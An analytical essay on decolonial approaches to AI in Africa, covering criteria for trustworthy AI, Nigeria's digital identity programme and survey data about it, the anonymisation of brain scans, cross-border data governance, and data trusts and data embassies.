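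The six questions don't cover whether the program works on Nigerian eyes. The pigmentation of the back of the eye varies between populations, so a program trained elsewhere might make more mistakes in Kano. The American list would include this under validity, which is a good reason to add decoloniality to such lists rather than replace them. The questions also don't cover whether patients the program refers can get treatment. Birhane's example of mammograms suggests that this may matter more to those patients than anything in the table.

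Wakunuma and colleagues write that AI that has not been decolonised "will not and should not be considered trustworthy for any context in Africa." Taken strictly, this means the clinic should distrust the program even if it were accurate and the nearest specialist were a day's journey away. The questions are more useful for negotiation. Before signing, the clinic could ask for instructions in Hausa, a copy of its images and a trial on Nigerian patients.

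### From questions to practice

The four authors concede part of this. They say they are not proposing "a fully formed framework", and that measuring diversity could become a "tick box exercise". Mohamed and colleagues similarly worry that developers may treat impact assessments as "secondary tasks" while their technical work goes on as before.

The chapter's criteria can also conflict. The easiest way to build a dataset that represents many African populations is to pool images from several countries, but each country or community is also meant to own its data and to store and process it locally. Engineers can sometimes train one program on data that stays in several places, though this costs more and needs computers at each site.

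A more troubling conflict is between respect for a culture and justice within it. *Beyond Categories of Caste* (2026), a study of caste bias in AI image generators, points out that caste in India is older than colonialism. It advises caution about decolonial approaches because people who favour upper-caste dominance can use them to present that dominance as the recovery of an indigenous tradition. Wakunuma and colleagues partly answer this concern. They want marginalised communities to help write the rules, and they quote a scholar who criticises "Third World fundamentalisms" as well as European ones. But an assessor who has to score cultural sensitivity still gets no advice on what to do when a local custom is unjust.

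The participants in the 2024 Nottingham workshop had asked for a set of requirements, a way of assessing them and a toolkit that people from the Global North and South would create together. The chapter makes a start on the first two. The nearest evidence of the method in use comes from one of the RAISE workshops, held in Nottingham in January 2025. *Responsible Generative AI for SMEs in UK and Africa* (Ochang, Eke and colleagues, 2025) reports that the firms spent three days commenting on a draft of the project's guidelines and also tried three assessment tools, from the British government, Microsoft and the European expert group.

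The firms found the tools useful but wanted to save their progress and return to their answers. They also asked for the guidelines to include a scoring system for deciding what to deal with first at each stage of their development, which is close to what the six questions lack.

This participation was real but limited. The people who commented ran businesses that use AI, and their interests may differ from those of customers, patients or data labellers. The report's abstract does not mention decoloniality or the chapter's five criteria.

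### Doubts about decolonising AI

Other scholars of decolonial AI want less precision than the chapter offers, or much more change. Mohamed and colleagues offer tactics, which they say do not lead to a conclusive method. They want engineers to question their assumptions as they work, and people far from the centres of power to teach those at the centre, which they call reverse tutelage. Two of the three worked at DeepMind, so they were partly addressing their own colleagues. They also warn that decolonial theory can reduce people's lives to a contest between "North and South". The chapter at least gives an auditor more to check than their tactics do, but a company can pass an audit without its engineers changing their minds.

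Mollema wants something far more radical, arguing that AI should be decolonised because it damages the environment, presents Western knowledge as universal, and strengthens an economic system that concentrates wealth. The proposed remedy is "disenclosure", the Cameroonian philosopher Achille Mbembe's term for taking down the barriers that colonial rule put up between people. Mollema fears that companies will adopt the language of decolonisation and invite a few marginalised people to take part, but otherwise carry on as before, and a certificate for decolonial AI would give them an obvious way to do this.

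That is a fair warning to Wakunuma and colleagues, but Mollema offers no substitute that the clinic in Kano could use. In the essay, Mollema calls what a decolonised world economy would look like an open question and leaves others to put the idea into practice.

Some go further and question whether AI can survive decolonisation. The South African researcher Rachel Adams, whom Mollema cites, wants people to be able to imagine a future without AI. Muldoon and Wu (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Colonial Matrix of Power*, argue that coloniality underpins the "structuring logic" of AI systems. If they are right, adding decoloniality as a requirement for trustworthy AI would not address the main problem. However, it is hard to know what evidence would count against a claim about the logic of a whole technology, while people can check and sometimes correct claims about a labeller's wages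 or the ownership of a dataset.

The Nigerian philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò objects from the opposite side in *Against Decolonisation*, a book that is not about AI. Nyamnjoh's (2024) review explains that Táíwò supports decolonisation in its original sense of political and economic self-government. He opposes extending it to culture and ideas because he thinks this denies Africans' ability to make foreign ideas their own. In his view, an African who finds a European idea convincing is then suspected of having a colonised mind. Nyamnjoh replies that this description fits some decolonial thinkers but not more moderate ones, including two whom Táíwò discusses at length.

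Wakunuma and colleagues are among the moderates, since they accept knowledge from the North. Most of their six questions would also survive Táíwò's objection, because who owns a dataset, who profits from a mine and what a worker earns are matters of economic self-government, which he supports. His objection would apply more to the question about beliefs and values. If the doctors in Kano compared a Nigerian program with an American one and preferred the American one, an assessor would have to decide whether they had chosen freely or were still under the influence of colonial rule, and the chapter gives no way to tell.

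## Control of African data, Nigeria's digital identity programme and brain data

Data sovereignty, one of the five criteria in the decoloniality chapter, means that a country or community controls how data about it are collected, stored and used. People usually call for it in response to data colonialism, where outsiders keep most of the benefit from the data. Data governance is a more neutral term, because any organisation that holds data needs rules for handling them, whoever benefits.

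A foreign company with good data governance might ask patients in Accra for proper consent and protect their scans well, yet own the scans and keep all the profit from software trained on them. A government can have sovereignty over data without good governance if it keeps every record on its own servers but lets any official read them.

### Data, algorithms and power

In the roadmap chapter, *Towards Shaping the Future of Responsible AI in Africa* (2023), Eke, Chintu and Wakunuma compare the power of those who hold data and algorithms to that of COVID-19 vaccine makers, who kept their intellectual property rights while poorer countries waited for doses. An AI system needs both data and algorithms, so those who own them can choose whose problems it solves.

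The comparison also shows the limits of ownership. Moderna promised in October 2020 not to enforce its vaccine patents during the pandemic, but African manufacturers still lacked the factories and technical knowledge to make the vaccine. Owning a dataset is similarly of little use without computers to process it. Unlike doses, data can be shared without being used up, so a hospital that gives a company a copy of its scans still has them. But the hospital loses some bargaining power, which matters most when the company can't get similar scans elsewhere.

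Wakunuma and colleagues call for data to be stored, processed and owned locally, but the first obstacle they see is dependence on large technology companies. African organisations rely on these companies for chips, operating systems and programming tools, and many rent storage from Amazon, Google or Microsoft. They write that renting can be expensive and makes it harder to keep data inside national borders. They add that the same companies increasingly pay for discussions of AI policy in Africa, which gives the companies influence over the rules.

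Data storage, processing and ownership can be split between countries. If an American company runs a data centre in Lagos, the data stay in Nigeria but a foreign company controls the machines. A Nigerian university could store encrypted files in Frankfurt and still control access to them by holding the only key. The decoloniality chapter also doesn't specify who should own the data. It mentions citizens, local institutions and nations as if they wanted the same thing, but a citizen may have good reason to keep data from the state.

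### Nigeria's identity number

Nigeria's National Identity Management Commission, created by law in 2007, runs a central database of citizens and legal residents. People enrol at a designated centre and give their personal details and biometric data (fingerprints, iris scans and a facial image). The commission then assigns each person a National Identification Number (NIN), which links their records in the database and which other organisations use to check their identity.

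Nigerians now need the number to open a bank account or get a SIM card, according to THISDAY's *Ethical Problems in AI and Digital Legislation in Nigeria (Part 2)* (2025). In April 2022 the government ordered telephone companies to block outgoing calls from SIM cards without a linked number, which affected tens of millions of lines. Enrolment rose from 56 million in June 2021 (*Digital Identity in Nigeria*) to 101.6 million in July 2023 (Okunoye, 2024). Compulsion presumably explains much of the increase.

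In *Nigeria's Digital Identification (ID) Management Program*, Eke, Oloyede and colleagues (2022) asked which effects of this system worried Nigerians most. They first sent open questions to 38 experts from universities and civil society, and 20 replied. They left out people from industry because many companies were working with the commission. They drew ten concerns from the replies for an online questionnaire, which they shared on WhatsApp, Facebook, LinkedIn, Twitter and Instagram.

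The questionnaire drew 305 responses. Of the 274 people who had enrolled, 182 (66%) did not trust the government to use their data responsibly. The researchers asked these people, and those with doubts about enrolling, what worried them most. Respondents could choose more than one concern.

| Concern | Share who chose it |
|---|---|
| Privacy and security of data | 75.6% |
| Human rights abuses | 54.9% |
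| Discrimination or exclusion | 54.5% |
| Lack of effective data protection rules | 53.1% |
| Irresponsible sharing by officials | 49.3% |
| Data theft | 47.4% |
| More state surveillance | 44.6% |
| Commercial use of the data | 41.8% |
| Lack of informed consent | 38.5% |
| Role of international technology companies | 25.8% |

The percentages match a total of 213 people, the 182 who distrusted the government plus the 31 who had not enrolled. The ranking therefore seems to leave out the 92 who trusted the government, so it describes the worries of doubters rather than of Nigerians in general. Still, 161 people chose privacy and security, a narrow majority of all 305.

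The sample is also weak because more than a third of the respondents had postgraduate education and all of them used the internet. Eke and colleagues think the even spread of gender and education makes the results easier to generalise, but it doesn't help if the population is distributed differently. Okunoye's fieldwork in Ajegunle, a poor part of Lagos, reached people an online survey would easily miss. They described enrolment as difficult and doubted that the number helped them earn a living.

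Foreign companies came last on the list of concerns, although they are central to Eke's writing on data colonialism. Most of the others were about what the Nigerian state might do with the data or fail to prevent.

### What could go wrong, and what did

The legal concern in 2022 was that Nigeria had no data protection statute, only a regulation that its information technology agency issued in 2019. The main ethical concern was exclusion. Some old people's fingerprints have faded, a few people are born without any, and others are too ill to travel to an enrolment centre. If the state and the banks accept only this form of identification, these people could lose pensions or credit. Enrolment is also compulsory, and the commission does not tell people precisely who will see their data, so they cannot give informed consent.

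The social concern was mistrust, and Nigerians had reasons for it. In 2001 the French company Sagem won a contract to make 70 million identity cards. It produced about 37 million before the project ended in a bribery scandal, and it is still unclear what happened to the personal data it collected. The commission nevertheless uses a biometric system from IDEMIA, which Eke and colleagues describe as the same company after several changes of name. In August 2020 the commission also released a mobile app that revealed the personal details of random citizens, then withdrew it two days later.

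The paper recommends that the government publish the technical design and the role of each company, starting with IDEMIA, and consult citizens through juries, assemblies and public dialogues. The government should preferably replace the central database with a decentralised system, so that one breach would expose less data. If it keeps the central database, it should publish its risk assessments and guarantee by law that nobody will use the data for discrimination, intrusive surveillance or unacceptable military purposes.

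Decentralisation would not be enough by itself. The paper itself criticises the separate databases that Nigerian agencies already keep in "unsecured silos". It favours Estonia's system, where citizens have clear control over how their data is used. Nigeria would have to copy that control as well as the separate databases.

Parliament has since dealt with the largest legal gap through the Data Protection Act of 2023, which gave people enforceable rights over their data and created a commission to protect them. THISDAY's *Ethical Problems in AI and Digital Legislation in Nigeria (Part 3)* (2025) calls the Act a critical milestone but says its success will depend on investment, coordination between institutions and vigilant regulators. The Act exempts public authorities from many of its duties when they process data to investigate crime or protect national security, so it protects people less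 from state surveillance than from careless companies.

The security problems have continued. GlobalDev, a blog on development research, reports that in June 2024 unauthorised websites were selling Nigerians' personal data, including their NINs. It also mentions reports from 2025 that more than 6,000 citizens of neighbouring Niger had obtained NINs.

The Nigerian government owns this database and decides what it is for. The programme would do well on the chapter's criterion of data sovereignty if that is judged by who owns and controls the data, and it would do better if every server were moved to Abuja. But government ownership and local servers would not reassure someone who fears that officials will sell her records or use them to track her. Foreign involvement is a separate and large problem. *Biometric coloniality digital consensus and the biometric state in Africa* cites an estimate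 that the global biometrics market, in which African governments are customers, is worth $50.6 billion a year.

### Why brain scans are hard to anonymise

A head scan can show the face as well as the brain, and software can reconstruct a recognisable face from it. Researchers therefore blur or remove the face before sharing a scan, or keep only the brain. In *Pseudonymisation of neuroimages and data protection*, Eke, Aasebø and colleagues (2021) explain that people can still be identified because the folds and connections of each brain are individual. They cite work in which a program recognised people from brain images with 99.6% accuracy. Removing the face can also make a scan less useful for research.

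That figure overstates the practical danger, because an intruder can't scan a stranger's brain in public and would need a second scan already linked to the person's name. But such scans exist in hospital files, and the 2021 paper mentions children who posted pictures of their own brains online after taking part in a study.

Under European law, data are anonymous if nobody can reasonably identify the person from them, and pseudonymised if somebody could still do so with additional information. The law protects pseudonymised data as personal data. American health privacy law uses a looser standard, de-identification, which accepts a low risk that somebody will recognise the person. A brain scan that an American hospital may treat as de-identified can therefore still count as personal data in Europe. Stronger methods of protecting identity, such as averaging many people's scans, usually destroy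 much of what a scientist wants to study.

### Rules for sharing across borders

In *International data governance for neuroscience* (2022), Eke and colleagues show how such differences can stop research. In 2019, Finland's National Institute for Health and Welfare stopped sending data to the laboratory of Francis Collins, then head of the US National Institutes of Health, because of concerns about European data protection law. This interrupted a diabetes project that had used 32,000 DNA samples. The laws also differ in how they treat data about people who have died. American health privacy law protects it for 50 years after death, while the European regulation covers only the living.

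The framework they propose would cover data from collection to deletion. When researchers collect scans, for instance, they would need consent forms that allow sharing abroad. When they archive the scans, they would have to settle who controls them, who pays and how long to keep them. The paper makes four recommendations:

- Plan data governance before a project starts, and put the plan in the grant application.
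- Write common principles with researchers, funders, civil society and others from many countries.
- Build practical tools, such as short guides to sharing data between two particular countries.
- Train neuroscientists, especially in countries with less money.

The guides would probably help most, because individual researchers now have to work out foreign law themselves, and cautious institutions may refuse to share data. But if two laws are incompatible, governments would have to change them, because a guide can only explain them. The paper is also an example of the imbalance Eke criticises elsewhere. Its thirteen authors note that European and North American perspectives dominate neuroscience, yet none of them lists an African affiliation.

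### Neurotechnology and the missing scans

Neurotechnology covers devices that record, stimulate or interact with the brain and nerves, from scanners to implants. Eke (2024), in *Ethics and Governance of Neurotechnology in Africa*, wants African governments to act before these devices spread, rather than start late as they did with AI. He cites a UNESCO count of 1,400 neurotechnology companies, half of them in the United States, 35% in Europe and the rest in Asia. One consequence is that many devices for electroencephalography, which records the brain's electrical activity through sensors on the scalp, don't work well with Black people's hair.

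He also warns that companies might run unethical trials in African countries with weak rules, but his evidence comes from AI, and he gives no case involving a neurotechnology company. More than 30 African countries had data protection laws by 2024, but Eke thinks these laws do not deal adequately with devices that could reveal emotions or imagined speech. Some scholars want new human rights, often called neurorights, to protect the mind. Eke considers it more practical to amend data protection law, which existing regulators could enforce.

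Like the book chapters, the 2024 paper calls for African data. *FAIR African brain data* (Wogu, Ogoh and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team including Eke collected brain scans in Nigeria. FAIR stands for findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable, meaning that other researchers can locate the data and use them with their own software. The team had found no African brain datasets in major repositories, so they gathered scans from three sites and paid for the work themselves.

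Two of the sites had 1.5-tesla scanners and the third had a 0.3-tesla scanner, while researchers in rich countries normally use 3 or 7 tesla. A stronger magnetic field generally gives a more detailed picture. The usual programs for removing faces could not handle the Nigerian scans, so the team removed the faces by hand. An AI program designed to turn hospital scans into research-quality images also failed. Networks were too slow to send the files, so people carried them on CDs. Centres had also deleted some images because they lacked storage.

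The team also surveyed 59 researchers and students from 18 African countries about the most serious barrier. Technical problems and money each received 33.9% of the answers, cultural problems 10.2%, and ethical and legal problems 6.8%. The sample was small and recruited through professional networks and social media, but the difference is large, with about 40 people choosing technology or money and four choosing ethics or law. Most African brain data are missing because nobody has made, kept or shared them in a usable form, and a law against sending scans abroad does not stop hospitals from deleting them.

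### Keeping data at home

Several African countries nevertheless require organisations to store personal data locally, and forbid transfers abroad without permission from a regulator or the person concerned. Governments cite national security, privacy and the local digital economy. One survey respondent mentioned mistrust of outsiders, which can come from past exploitation. These are serious reasons, but Wogu and colleagues point out that the rules cover any brain scan that counts as personal data, and often ignore how health research works.

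Ogoh and Eke worked on both this paper and the decoloniality chapter, published the same year. The chapter recommends local data storage as a way to achieve sovereignty, while the paper discusses laws that require it under ethical and legal challenges. The two positions are compatible if researchers may keep the original data at home and send a copy abroad under agreed conditions, but not if local storage means no copy may leave.

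A strict rule would be expensive because many small countries would each have to pay for secure storage and the staff to run it. According to the 2022 neuroscience paper, a typical research protocol can produce nearly 50 gigabytes per participant in one visit. At that rate, a study of 1,000 people would need about 50 terabytes, not counting backups.

Strict localisation could also defeat one of the main reasons for collecting African data. If ten countries each scan 100 people and none may share the scans, no researcher can directly study all 1,000 people together, and software developers abroad will keep training their programs on data from other populations. The neuroscience paper describes a similar case in genetics, where an international Alzheimer's project restricted sharing outside the European Union because of data protection law. The project now runs separate analyses, which cost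 more and make the data less valuable.

Nigeria has chosen a less strict rule. Data may go abroad if the recipient is bound by a law, contract, code of conduct or similar arrangement that gives adequate protection, according to FieldTrip's *Ethics and lawful basis for data processing*, slides from a 2025 brain-imaging workshop in the country. In the slides, researchers are also told that regulations "are not an excuse for not sharing your data".

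### Data trusts and data embassies

Data trusts and data embassies are two ways to keep control of data regardless of where it is stored. In a data trust, independent trustees manage data, or people's rights over data, and have a legal duty to act for those people. A trust for Nigerian brain scans could let a university in Brazil use them to study dementia, deny access to an advertising company, and charge a drug company a fee that pays for scanners. The trustees could keep the files in Nigeria or abroad.

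H3Africa, a programme for genetic research in Africa, has used part of this idea, although it is not a trust. Its researchers deposited data in a European archive, but a committee set up by the programme decides who may use the data.

A data embassy is a set of servers in another country that remain under the control of the state that owns the data. Estonia agreed in 2017 to put one in Luxembourg, where it keeps copies of essential government records in case of a cyberattack or invasion. The agreement protects the site much as diplomatic law protects an embassy. An African government with unreliable electricity could keep its records safe this way, though it would need a host it trusted to honour the agreement.

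A data embassy would protect the identity database against fire or war, but the same officials would remain in charge of it. It would therefore address citizens' fears about foreign governments but not about their own. Legally independent trustees could refuse improper requests and defend their refusals in court. They would be less useful for the identity number itself, because the state has to use that database every day and people cannot withdraw from a compulsory system.

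The decoloniality chapter, the identity paper and the neuroscience paper don't recommend either arrangement. Eke's work suggests that, at least for research, he should prefer the one that puts control over access ahead of the location of the servers. He wants Africans to own their brain data and other scientists to be able to reuse them, and his team meant to share its Nigerian scans through brainlife.io, a platform led by their co-author Franco Pestilli at the University of Texas. The identity paper adds that whoever controls access must answer to the people in the database, even if it is an African government.

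A data trust fits both requirements better than compulsory local storage or a data embassy. It would still need money for lawyers, staff and servers, and the most likely funders at present are foreign. BRIDGE also has a foreign funder, the Wellcome Trust. A funder can influence the trustees because it can end the grant, even if it owns none of the scans.
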